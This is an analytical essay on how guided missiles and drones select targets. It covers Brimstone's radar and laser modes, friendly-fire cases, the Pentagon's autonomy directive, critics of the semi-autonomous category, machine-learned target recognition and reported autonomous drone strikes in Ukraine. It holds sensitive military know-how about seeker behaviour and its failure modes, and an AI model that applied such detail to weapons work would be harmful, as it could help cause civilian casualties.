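Brimstone's designers wanted as little human involvement after launch as possible. Think Defence, a British defence website, traces the missile to a 1981 Royal Air Force (RAF) requirement for a weapon against Soviet tank columns. The RAF expected to be heavily outnumbered and to have no time to replace lost crews, so each aircraft had to destroy many tanks and survive to fly again. The government stopped the project in 1990 but revived it after the Gulf War. In 1996 Brimstone beat four rivals, including a missile with an imaging infrared seeker.

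The missile's airframe came from Hellfire, but its seeker was a radar with a wavelength of about three millimetres, which works through smoke, fog and darkness. The crew gives the missile an area to search. The missile flies there, compares radar echoes with a stored library of target types, and attacks something that matches. Missiles in a salvo can divide the vehicles among themselves by position and order of release. The crew can also pick a particular target before launch, in what CSIS calls direct mode. If the crew sets only an area, the missile selects which vehicle to attack there.

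Brimstone entered service in March 2005, when British forces in Iraq and Afghanistan were fighting insurgents who had no tank columns. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the missile's fire-and-forget radar seeker had been a challenge for military planners since then. According to Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, the rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until impact. The article explains that a bus full of children looks much the same on radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents. Think Defence writes that the seeker could tell a tank from a truck. Both accounts can be right, because recognizing a type of vehicle doesn't identify the people inside it.

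In August 2007 the Ministry of Defence ordered a laser seeker to go alongside the radar. Development cost about £10 million, compared with £370 million for the original missile, and converting each missile cost £35,000 to £45,000. The new version flew its first operational sortie over Iraq in December 2008, and Flight International reports that crews first fired it in Afghanistan late in 2009.

There were probably other reasons for the change besides the rules of engagement. The manufacturer had offered a laser version in 2000, before the war in Afghanistan, and the ministry had not taken it up. Forces in Afghanistan also needed to hit buildings and people, and a radar made for finding armour was poorly suited to this. Hawser writes in *FIRE AND BRIMSTONE* that they wanted accuracy of less than a metre in confined or urban areas. The laser therefore widened the range of possible targets and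 kept a person involved. *Brimstone* (2018), a brochure from the manufacturer, MBDA, promotes both advantages.

Crews can now use the laser alone, the radar alone or, for fast vehicles among clutter, both together. In 2014 trials on Reaper drones, crews sometimes tracked targets by hand over a satellite link, and Battle Updates reports that the two sensors together produced direct hits. How much control the operator keeps in the combined mode depends on which sensor the missile follows if the laser and radar indicate different targets.

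### What the reported results mean

The best-known claim for the laser version is a success rate of about 98 per cent. Army Recognition gives "greater than 98% mission success" for Libya and Afghanistan together. Defense Media Network gives 98 per cent for Libya alone, from more than 120 missiles, without naming a source. Military Wiki, which is useful mainly as a lead, says Air Chief Marshal Sir Stephen Dalton put the share of missiles that "did exactly what we expected" at 98.3 to 98.7 per cent. Two failures in 120 to 150 firings would produce that range, so the figures probably all come from the RAF.

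They are plausible but hard to check, because the RAF would not tell Flight International how many of the missiles it had fired in Afghanistan. A missile that followed the laser to the wrong house would still have done what the crew expected, so the percentage measures how well the missile worked, not how often people chose the right target.

| Occasion | Guidance | Missiles | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
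| Trials in California, 2005 | Radar | 31 | 30 hits |
| Libya, 2011 | Mostly laser | More than 120 | About 98% success |
| Attack near Sebha, Libya, September 2011 | Radar | 22 | Seven or eight vehicles seen burning |
| Reaper trials, 2014 | Laser and radar | 9 | 9 hits |
| Iraq and Syria, November 2014 to September 2016 | Not stated | 230 | No rate given |

The attack near Sebha differed from the others. On 15 September, two Tornado aircraft fired 22 radar-guided missiles, 12 of them in one salvo, at a large group of Libyan government armoured vehicles that NATO had found in the desert. The British government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011) says this was the first use of the salvo technique in action. The attack started seven or eight fires, about one for every three missiles, but this is not a hit rate, because a vehicle can be wrecked without burning and two missiles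 may strike the same one. The British government thought that more vehicles had probably been destroyed or badly damaged.

Two months earlier, according to Think Defence, one dual-mode Brimstone had destroyed a tank hiding in an alley without damaging the buildings around it. The same air force thus used both methods in the same war, firing the radar salvo at a group of vehicles that NATO had already identified as military and generally using the laser where a mistake of a few metres could kill civilians. Much of the identification near Sebha came from the vehicles' location, as it had for Maverick pilots over Kuwait.

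### Keeping the picture: weapons with a video link

A third arrangement sends the seeker's picture back to an operator, who can move the lock during the flight. Walleye had a radio link for this in the 1970s. Israel's Spike missiles can use an optical fibre that unwinds behind them, much like the one Hughes proposed to the U.S. Army in the 1980s. Spike's gunner can lock the seeker and leave, or keep watching and correct the aim.

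The operator gets a closer look at the target than a laser operator does. A soldier with a laser sees the tank from the same distance throughout the attack, while the picture from a missile improves as it approaches, though unfortunately the best view comes last. If the imagined missile had a seeker like Javelin's, the operator would have an even chance of recognising the vehicle's class 4.2 seconds before impact and of identifying its type 2.6 seconds before, based on the distances worked out earlier. A sharper camera would give the operator more time.

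A video link can be of little help when the operator sees a problem too late, as a NATO attack on a railway bridge at Grdelica, Serbia, showed in April 1999. The crew used an AGM-130, a rocket-powered bomb with a video link. It hit a passenger train that had come onto the bridge just before impact. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the operator had seen the train with less than a second to go. NATO later admitted it had shown the video faster than real time, so the operator may have had somewhat longer. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it also hit the train. At least ten people died.

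Some data links don't carry video. Britain's requirement for a longer-range missile, SPEAR 3, includes a two-way link so that people can give the missile a new target in flight. An operator using such a link may rely on information from elsewhere, such as another aircraft's sensor, and may never see what the missile's seeker detects.

### Does holding the laser give more control?

The case for laser designation is strongest when something changes after launch or someone discovers a mistake. The person operating the laser can still intervene, while the crew of an image-locked missile without a data link cannot. Having to keep a laser on each target also limits how many attacks one person can make at a time, which may leave more time to think about each one.

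But a person who misidentifies a target before launch usually doesn't notice the mistake in the 16 seconds that follow. On 17 February 1991, an American Apache crew fired Hellfires at two vehicles that they took for Iraqi. The missiles followed the laser to an American Bradley and M113 troop carrier, and two soldiers died. The crew could have moved the beam at any point during both flights, but they still believed the vehicles were Iraqi.

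Laser designation would probably not have saved the British Fusiliers nine days later either, because nobody realised the mistake until both missiles had hit.

The January strike on the marines is a better case for the laser, because the ground controller had to describe the Iraqi tank's position by radio. If someone on the ground had marked the tank with a laser, the mark would have replaced the description. The A-10 can carry a sensor that detects such a mark, so a laser could have shown the pilot where to look even if the missile was infrared-guided.

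This remedy can endanger the soldier holding the laser. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that these sensors, and the seekers of laser-guided weapons, sometimes lock on to the designator itself or to light scattered near it. The sensors have done this even when aircraft approached from directions recommended in the Joint Chiefs' manual, so the Joint Chiefs tell crews to confirm the target by other means as well.

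Control may also be split among several people. The manual describes attacks in which a controller who cannot see the target relays calls between the pilot and the soldier with the laser, while a commander elsewhere has approved the attack. Palumbo's remark that the source of the beam is largely responsible for target selection applies better to a pilot who finds, marks and attacks a target alone than to a soldier who holds the beam where someone else has asked for it. If the commander discovers a mistake, the message has to reach that soldier while the weapon is in flight.

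A person in the loop does not guarantee a good outcome, even when everyone follows the rules. In a debate published by Parallel Parliament, a British minister called an incident involving a Reaper drone "highly regrettable" but said that its crew had followed procedure and the rules of engagement. The minister also said that there was always a human in the loop.

Continuous designation gives the operator more control, but mainly during the missile's flight. It does little to improve the judgement made before launch, where the Apache crew and the Fusiliers' attackers went wrong.

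### The choice in 2026

Some forces have moved from image locks towards lasers. Defense Industry Daily's *AGM-65E Laser-Guided Maverick Missiles* describes a 2014 U.S. Marine Corps plan to convert 500 infrared Mavericks to laser guidance, which would nearly double the stock of laser models. The new seeker is better at finding the laser spot again after smoke or dust has hidden it. The U.S. Air Force has been converting older Mavericks too. Aircraft crews can redirect the converted missiles, but they can no longer leave as soon as they have fired.

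Newer missiles increasingly carry more than one kind of guidance, so crews need not choose between laser designation and fire-and-forget. MBDA's *BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) still lists laser guidance, combined laser and radar guidance, and fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once. In 2021 Britain chose the American JAGM missile, which also combines a laser seeker with radar, over Brimstone for its new Apache helicopters. Ministers said they preferred JAGM because it would be ready sooner.

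The latest version, Brimstone 3, is arriving late. On 19 October 2026 the Ministry of Defence said it had clearance to use the missile on Protector, the RAF's new armed drone. The ministry had forecast that Brimstone 3 would reach initial operating capability in November, but Think Defence had seen no confirmation when it updated its history of the missile on the 30th.

A Protector drone's crew sits far from the target's fire, so the oldest argument for fire-and-forget, protecting the aircrew, hardly applies. The drone itself can still be shot down while it waits to guide a missile, and although it can carry up to 18 Brimstones, one crew can mark only a limited number of targets at a time. These drawbacks are not much of a reason to give up the laser when attacking a few vehicles in a town, but they matter against a large armoured force with air defences, which is the kind of enemy the RAF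 first ordered Brimstone to fight.

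## Why locking before launch counted as human selection

Nobody can recall a Javelin or an infrared Maverick after launch, but the Pentagon and many analysts treat both as weapons whose targets a person selects. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, give the usual reason. The operator has already chosen a target, and the seeker has locked onto it, before the missile leaves. Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises:

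1. A person saw this particular object and chose to attack it.
2. The person could see before firing that the seeker had locked onto it.
3. The seeker has no idea of types of target, so it cannot prefer another one.
4. The flight is too short for much to change.

The selection is human because a person chooses the object. The other premises are reasons to expect the missile to hit that object and not something else.

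### How well the premises hold up

Pilots and gunners often cannot tell what kind of vehicle they are looking at, but they can still pick out one warm patch and decide to attack it. The A-10 pilots who hit the British Warriors did this, so the premise that a human selects the target was true of that attack even though the vehicles were friendly. The premise is about who made the decision and does not imply that the decision was a good one.

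An operator can select a target without seeing an image of it. Scharre and Horowitz describe air combat beyond visual range, where the pilot relies on radar data, the other aircraft's height and speed, and electronic identification signals. They count the pilot's decision to fire as human selection. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* suggests that whoever shot down the airliner MH17 over Ukraine in 2014 may have mistaken it on radar for a military transport, in which case a person selected the airliner.

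Seeing the lock before firing lets the operator catch some mistakes. A pilot who notices the cross hairs on the wrong building can release the lock and start again. But the display only marks a place in the picture, so it does not help an operator who has misidentified what is there. In the 1998 Maverick firings, pilots launched five missiles at the wrong object even though they could check the lock on the screen.

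Good evidence supports the claim that the classical trackers in these missiles do not distinguish types of target. A lock can still drift from the chosen object, such as a tank, to the earth bank beside it. The tracker does not rank the bank above the tank, but it has no way to reject the bank.

A classical seeker has no categories for objects, so when it ends up on a different object, it has not picked that object for being a truck or an ambulance. This is a good reason to call the result an accident, but not to think such accidents are rare.

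A 14-second Javelin flight leaves no time for a long search for a new target, but a civilian could still easily reach the original target after launch. In that time, a person can walk about 20 metres and a car at 50 kilometres an hour can cover nearly 200.

Scharre and Horowitz illustrate this with two weapons that home on enemy radars. Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives into any radar matching its criteria, can fly 500 kilometres at up to 185 kilometres an hour, so it can search for at least 2.7 hours. The American HARM missile flies 90 kilometres at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, which takes about four and a half minutes. A crew has to know of a particular radar before firing a HARM, because the missile has no time to search for one.

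The difference is larger than these times suggest, because the area a target could have reached grows with the square of the time. A vehicle driving at speed v could be anywhere within an area of π(vt)² after time t. For a vehicle at 36 kilometres an hour, this gives:

| Time since the person chose the target | Farthest the vehicle could be | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds (Javelin at 2,000 metres) | 140 m | 0.06 km² |
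| 4.5 minutes (HARM at full range) | 2.7 km | 23 km² |
| 2.7 hours (Harpy at full range) | 97 km | About 30,000 km² |

A seeker locked before launch follows the vehicle from the start, so it doesn't have to search this area, whereas one that locks on in flight may have to search some of it and may find a different vehicle there.

### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

American policy relies almost entirely on the premise that the operator chooses the target. The Department of Defense set out this policy in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, and replaced that text with a revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

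An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Many autonomous weapons need special approval from three senior officials, but semi-autonomous weapons do not.

The line between the two categories depends on what it means to select a target, and the two versions of the directive word this differently:

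| Term | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | The "determination" that an individual target or specific group is to be engaged | The "identification" of an individual target or specific group for engagement |
| Specific target group | Not defined | A "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks |
| A whole type, such as one model of tank | Not mentioned | Does not count as a specific target group |
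| Laser- and wire-guided munitions | Outside the directive | Outside the directive |

Horowitz, by then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the 2023 changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. The new wording of target selection is a little awkward, because both versions also let a semi-autonomous weapon identify potential targets by itself. Presumably "for engagement" is meant to show that selection is still a decision to attack.

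The definition of a group matters more. An operator can select a particular column and let the weapon choose which tank to hit, but cannot select every tank of a certain model and leave the weapon to find them. By this standard, Brimstone's attack near Sebha in 2011 would probably count as semi-autonomous, because NATO had already found that group of vehicles. Sending the same missiles to search an area for any armour would not count.

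It is unclear how long a group of targets remains the same group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. At 36 kilometres an hour, each tank could be anywhere within 12 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 450 square kilometres. The directive does not specify whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

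### How homing missiles fit the scheme

Maverick and Javelin fit a clause that lets a weapon guide itself to selected targets, as long as the operator keeps control of the selection. Another clause covers "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch missiles, which must rely on tactics and procedures "to maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are the selected ones when the seeker switches on. The acquisition basket is the area in which the seeker can find a target.

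This condition makes little sense for a missile locked before launch, because its seeker is already on and tracking a target. For a missile that locks on in flight, it is the main safeguard. Suppose that the seeker switches on over a square of ground 300 metres on each side, and that other vehicles are scattered at random with a density of d per square kilometre. If A is the area of the square, the chance that it contains none of them is

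P = e^(−dA).

With one other vehicle per square kilometre, the chance is 91 per cent. With ten, it falls to 41 per cent. Javelin's view at 2,000 metres is 35 metres across, so even with ten vehicles per square kilometre it would contain no others about 99 per cent of the time, and the gunner can check by looking. Such estimates are unreliable where there is traffic, because vehicles bunch together on roads. The directive sets no minimum probability.

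The directive excludes laser- and wire-guided munitions because it classes them as manually guided by the operator. It therefore covers an infrared Maverick but not a laser-guided one. This is reasonable insofar as someone has to keep aiming at the target, although the laser seeker still finds the reflected light by itself.

Because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes the word "intended", a Maverick remains semi-autonomous even if its lock drifts from a tank to a friendly truck. Nobody meant it to attack the truck, and the Department of Defense would call the result an unintended engagement. The department's definition of failure includes human error as well as faulty software, so it can also cover a pilot's mistaken lock. The semi-autonomous category therefore describes how people mean to use a weapon and doesn't show how often the weapon hits the target they chose.

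The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does not require the operator to see the lock, bar the seeker from recognising target types, or limit the flight time. Other parts of the directive contain weaker versions of the first and last conditions, requiring weapons to give operators feedback on the system's status and to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the operator's intentions.

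The directive's wording may change. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite it. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum set a 90-day deadline for the update, in early September, and called for yearly reviews after that.

### How others classify homing missiles

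Scharre and Horowitz define a semi-autonomous weapon in almost the same way as the directive, as one meant to attack only what a human has decided to attack. They suggest "human-targeted weapons" as a clearer name. Their definition is not independent support for the directive, since Scharre was one of the 2012 version's main authors and Horowitz later worked on the policy at the Pentagon.

Their paper is useful mainly for explaining why missiles that lock on in flight should also count as human-targeted. Crews fire such a missile at a specific target, and its seeker has a limited view and little time to search. Its sensor may be just as sophisticated as one in a loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it finds a target. But the missile can search less ground, so it is of little use to a crew that has no particular target in mind.

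The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition, according to Scharre and Horowitz. Its 2021 position on autonomous weapons describes a weapon that strikes when its sensors detect something matching a general "target profile", so the user does not choose the specific target. A Maverick that its pilot has locked onto one vehicle does not fit this description. A missile that looks for a target in flight is harder to classify, because its user may have had a particular vehicle in mind while the seeker can lock onto anything with the right signature.

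British military doctrine long set a much higher standard for autonomy. Its 2017 edition reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent, and no tracker described so far comes close to that. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that this definition was out of step with those of other governments. It excludes both Javelin and the radar-guided Brimstone, so it does not help distinguish a missile locked by a gunner from one that searches for tanks.

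Other bodies acknowledge that homing missiles have some autonomy. JAPCC's *Platform Autonomy*, an article from a NATO-accredited air power centre, describes missiles that follow a target after lock-on as having "a kind of autonomy" for part of their mission. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by a Swedish peace research institute, covers guided munitions separately from loitering weapons, in a chapter that includes both "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" systems.

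### Critics of the semi-autonomous category

Gubrud (2015), a physicist writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the semi-autonomous category is much too broad. A weapon in this category may search for, identify, rank and attack targets by itself as long as an operator has selected the target, even if the operator did so before the weapon started looking. Gubrud asks what counts as selecting a target, and whether an operator can do it by location, type or behaviour. The 2023 directive ruled out selecting by type alone but left most of these questions open.

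Gubrud's main example is the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can search for an enemy fleet and pick out one ship in it without further contact with a person. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. But the missile has to compare an unknown ship with its stored data and accept an uncertain match, because it would never hit anything if a certain match were required. Gubrud considers this a decision by the machine, whatever the operator intended. Scharre and Horowitz avoid the word "decision" for anything a weapon does, because the word could raise questions about machine intelligence and free will.

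Gubrud quotes his colleague Heather Roff, who called the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "a distinction without a difference". In the Popular Science article, Roff describes a future in which robots fly over battlefields and check objects against a list of approved targets. A classical Maverick has no such list, and its pilot points it at one object before launch. Her criticism therefore applies much better to weapons that search for targets than to Maverick.

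However, Gubrud's proposed test would also cover Maverick and Javelin. Under this test, a weapon is autonomous once it needs no further human intervention to complete an attack, even if it does exactly what the operator wanted. Gubrud also suggests that, in weapons that automate most of the attack, a person should approve any decision that sensor data represent a previously selected target. Taken literally, this would rule out trackers, because a tracker makes that decision in every new picture.

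Scharre and Horowitz reply that if homing counts as selecting, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War and the debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". They also point out that people have been unable to recall most projectiles since the sling and stone. Gubrud answers that the debate is about future weapons, and that a treaty could list and exempt older ones.

Scharre and Horowitz argue that a definition covering many existing weapons is almost certainly wrong because autonomous weapons generally do not exist yet, but this assumes the point Gubrud disputes. Gubrud's treaty, however, would need a reason to exempt Javelin and ban the anti-ship missile. An obvious reason is that Javelin's gunner picked out an individual vehicle and locked the seeker onto it before firing, but this is the kind of distinction Gubrud wanted to avoid.

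The existing missiles that Gubrud specifically calls autonomous in operation are those whose seekers are out of range at launch and find the target later. The criticism is stronger for these missiles, because nobody sees what the seeker locks onto, and whether it finds the right target depends on what else is in its view. The directive puts them in the same category as Javelin, so evidence that a Javelin gunner selects the target does not show that the category's name fits every missile in it.

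### Who objected before 2012

Nearly every modern military now uses homing munitions, according to CNAS's *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014). Scharre and Horowitz write that armed forces have used such weapons widely "for decades without significant concerns". The first mass-produced American one, a torpedo that listened for submarines, was first used in combat in May 1943 (CNAS, 2021). The German Wren torpedo of the same war ran straight for 400 metres and then homed on the noise of a ship's propeller.

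Both torpedoes found their targets after launch, so nobody could check for a lock before firing. Armed forces were using them more than 20 years before Walleye pilots could see a lock on a screen. The visible lock may have made it easier to believe that a human had selected the target, but homing weapons had already spread without it.

People objected to fire-and-forget missiles before 2012, but the complaints about Maverick and Javelin were mostly about poor performance, mistaken identity or faulty manufacture. They did not depend on any claim that the seeker had selected the target.

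Two later weapons came closer to that question because both could search for targets, so software could have picked the individual vehicle. British forces in Afghanistan needed a person to watch an attack until impact, which made it hard to use the original radar-guided Brimstone. In 2005 the United States cancelled the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small cruise missile meant to circle over a battlefield looking for targets such as tanks. Gubrud attributes the cancellation to concerns about reliability, controllability and legality, and writes of longstanding resistance to such weapons within the American military.

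In 1987 the Red Cross's commentary on the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions warned that remote-controlled weapons and weapons linked to sensors were automating the battlefield and leaving soldiers with a smaller role. It did not single out missiles that a pilot or gunner had locked before firing.

The claim that fire-and-forget weapons in general raised no significant concerns for decades is therefore too strong. It is more accurate for missiles locked before launch, if "concerns" means doubts about who selected the target. Even for those missiles, a lack of protest is weak evidence that people had considered the question and approved. The directive's categories date only from 2012, so before then nobody had to decide which one applied to the Maverick.

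## What learned recognition adds to an operator-locked seeker

The seekers described so far could not classify objects, which was one reason for treating the lock as a human choice. Software that can classify them now runs on computers cheap enough to lose with every shot. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, describes a $50 to $100 drone module that contains a camera and a small computer.

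Learned recognition software assigns part of a picture to a class, such as tank or truck, with a confidence score. Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, rather than writing a description of each class. The training procedure adjusts the software until its answers mostly match the labels. A good recogniser can distinguish a tank from a haystack of the same size and brightness, which a contrast tracker cannot do.

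### What the confidence number means

In a common design, the software scores every class on its list and then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of class i = e^(sᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the score for class i and Σ means adding up over all the classes. If a patch scores 2 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for bus, the shares are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The answer is "tank", with a confidence of 67 per cent.

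A classifier whose only classes are tank, truck and bus will divide 100 per cent among those three even when the picture shows a combine harvester. Designers can add a background class or set a minimum score, but the harvester may still score highly as a tank. Unless someone has tested the classifier on pictures like those the weapon's camera will supply, a confidence of 67 per cent can't be taken to mean that two in three such answers are right.

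Nor does the class settle whose vehicle it is when both sides use the same model.

### Recognition with hand-written rules

Automatic target recognition predates learned recognition. In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers wrote most of the rules themselves. One approach, similar to one Gilbert and Giles proposed in 1978, compared an image patch's measured properties with stored values for each class. Another compared the patch with stored views of each vehicle. The engineers who planned a self-guiding Hellfire around 1980 wanted classification software to rank possible targets. Brimstone's radar mode compares echoes with a stored library.

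The number of stored views grows quickly. Ten vehicles seen from 72 directions, by day and by night, require 1,440 views. If each turret can point in eight directions, the total is 11,520, and a tank half hidden by a hedge may still match none of them well. With a trained recognizer, engineers don't have to list such cases, as long as the training examples cover them.

In the mid-1990s, DARPA and the U.S. Air Force collected radar images of vehicles for a recognition programme called MSTAR. Researchers still use those images to test machine-learning software.

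### Five jobs for the same software

A recogniser can do five different jobs for a seeker, and each makes a new kind of error possible:

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | New error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest targets before the lock | The whole picture | Boxes with class names | Operator trusts a wrong label or overlooks a vehicle without a box |
| Refine the aimpoint | The locked object and its surroundings | The object's outline, or a point on it | Outline takes in something else |
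| Keep hold through clutter | The lock and each new picture | The object's position, after a check of its class | Lock moves to another object of the same class |
| Find the target again after a loss | A record of the target and new pictures | The best match | Seeker resumes on a similar vehicle nearby |
| Search for a class after launch | An area and a list of classes | An object to attack | Weapon attacks something that nobody has looked at |

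Software that suggests targets may point out a faint vehicle that the operator would have missed, and it may also warn that a vehicle is civilian. According to CSIS, software from the Ukrainian company ZIR has classes for civilian cars and minivans as well as for tanks and infantry.

The operator may mistakenly treat the label as independent evidence. Suppose a pilot and the software each misjudge one vehicle in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong about one vehicle in 100. If the same blurred pictures cause all the errors, both are wrong about one in ten, and the label only makes the pilot more confident. The A-10 pilots who attacked the British Warriors already took them for T-54s or T-55s. A box marked "T-55" would have reinforced their mistake, although a correct label might have stopped the attack.

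Refining the aimpoint changes the least, because the operator has already chosen the target. It could help with faults like that of the G-model Maverick, whose gates grew too slowly. Software that finds a tank's outline can detect that the gate covers only the tank's upper half. But the outline may include too much. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports that software detecting drones in thermal images drew boxes that included letters from the on-screen display where the letters overlapped the target.

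A class check can also stop some locks from drifting. In Reischer's example of the vehicle and the bush, a recogniser should detect that the patch no longer looks like a vehicle. The check helps much less in a column of tanks. If the lock slides to the next tank, the class is still correct, and the confidence may even rise because the new tank is in clearer view.

After the seeker loses the target completely, the area that the target could be in keeps growing. For a target driving at 36 kilometres an hour, with ten other vehicles scattered over each square kilometre, the chance that at least one is in that area rises from 8 per cent after five seconds to 72 per cent after 20. If one is, the seeker has to tell the target from others of its class.

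Researchers call this re-identification. *VC-FeS* (2026), a method for thermal cameras, accounts for which sides of a vehicle are in view. It scored 61.2 per cent in infrared on a standard tracking measure, almost the same as in colour. The measure combines missed objects, false detections and mix-ups between objects, so the score does not mean the software found the right vehicle 61 per cent of the time.

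An error rate that hardly matters around a locked target can be unacceptable when the software searches a wide area for a class of target, because it has far more chances to be wrong. Suppose it mistakes one empty ten-metre square of ground in 100,000 for a tank. Around a locked target, it may have to examine 100 squares, so a false tank would turn up about once in 1,000 flights. Ten square kilometres contain 100,000 squares, so a search of that area would produce one false tank on average. If the area contained one real tank, about half of the tanks the software reported would be false.

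### What makers announce

Manufacturers now sell recognition software ready to build into weapons. Defense Advancement's *Teledyne FLIR OEM Expands Prism Ecosystem with New SKR Targeting Software* describes software for loitering munitions, low-cost missiles and other guided weapons. The software takes infrared or visible video and reports a target's position, identity, direction of motion and aimpoint. Those outputs could serve any of the five jobs.

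On 7 April, Teledyne FLIR OEM (2026), an American supplier of infrared cameras, announced a software upgrade, saying the software had evolved from automated targeting into a "unified, closed-loop autonomy platform" for guided weapons. That phrase is a sales description, not a test result, and it does not specify whether a person or the software picks the target.

*Multi-Mode, Mission-Ready* (ASDNews, 2025), an industry article, promotes a seeker that combines laser guidance with an infrared camera for times when the laser is unavailable or ineffective. The article says the seeker's processor "can host" recognition software to choose between possible aimpoints, but it does not establish that missiles in service have such software.

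### Final-approach software in Ukraine

More practical experience comes from small attack drones in Ukraine. The pilot flies by video link until a target comes into view. In a demonstration for CSIS, a pilot using a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law found a moving truck in the magnified part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over the flight.

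A drone pilot locks a target much as a Maverick pilot does, except that the drone is already in the air. In missile terms this is lock-on after launch, but a person sees and chooses the object, as with Walleye's data link. Drones use software to follow the locked target mainly because jamming often cuts the pilot's link during the last few hundred metres.

People in the industry call many of these systems AI, although they do different jobs. VGI-9, one of the most widely used, follows the point the pilot selected, which a classical tracker can also do. The Fourth Law adds a neural network that keeps redrawing the target's boundaries. ZIR's software goes further by detecting targets by class and locking onto them, which the company says it can do from a kilometre away.

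*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, uses "machine vision" to describe drones that store an image of the target and follow it but cannot distinguish targets by themselves. A drone sold as AI may therefore be no more able to recognise a tank than Javelin is.

CSIS writes that the software raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. It calls this three to four times better, but with those ranges the increase could be anywhere from 3.5 to eight times. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without such software, so their success rate would only about double.

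These figures rest largely on interviews with makers and soldiers, who may count success differently. A success may also leave a tank disabled rather than destroyed, because the software usually brings the drone to a tank or trench but cannot reliably hit a particular part of the tank.

The Institute for the Study of War gives a less favourable account, citing a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and in May 2025 called the technology "raw". The manufacturer said it generally worked on fixed-wing drones but was only mediocre on the small ones used along the front, which had trouble following moving targets.

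Reported ranges also differ. The same manufacturer said that the cameras on small drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, whereas CSIS gives an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in the best conditions. Different cameras could explain part of the gap. In a picture 640 pixels wide, a seven-metre tank is about six pixels long at 500 metres if the camera's field of view is 90 degrees, but nearly nine pixels long at one kilometre if the field of view is 30 degrees.

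According to the Institute for the Study of War, footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. This looks like the loss of lock seen in older trackers. Checking that the tracked object was still a vehicle might have prevented it, but the footage alone cannot show what software the drone was running.

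Such drones were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 with AI features, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says machine vision was widely used by August 2026, but only for locking onto targets that an operator had already chosen.

### Reports of drones that pick the object

The investigation examined an exception, a Russian drone strike on 6 July 2026 that killed a 19-year-old university student and two men, aged 41 and 48, near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia.

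Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to that station, and that software was to choose the final target there, such as a propane tank.

Meduza lists the evidence. The drone was one of about six that emitted no radio signals, and it had a camera but no antenna for an operator's link. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia does not sell this computer in Russia but resellers offer it. The memory was unencrypted, and the experts said the code showed which kinds of target the software could recognise.

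The code is the strongest part of this evidence. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either, and this kind of computer can also navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, as the investigators think this one did. But the experts who described the code were working for one side in the war. The New York Times photographed computers from two other drones, and its article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

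According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before reaching the target. The three people therefore seem to have died because of a navigation failure, and we can infer little from the explosion's location about which target the software had selected.

A Ukrainian case is older but less certain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes, as unconfirmed, a report from that June that Ukrainian forces tested drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Once switched to "Terminator mode", the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Kokhanovskyy also said nobody could watch the drones'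 video, so any evidence of what they hit must have come from another source.

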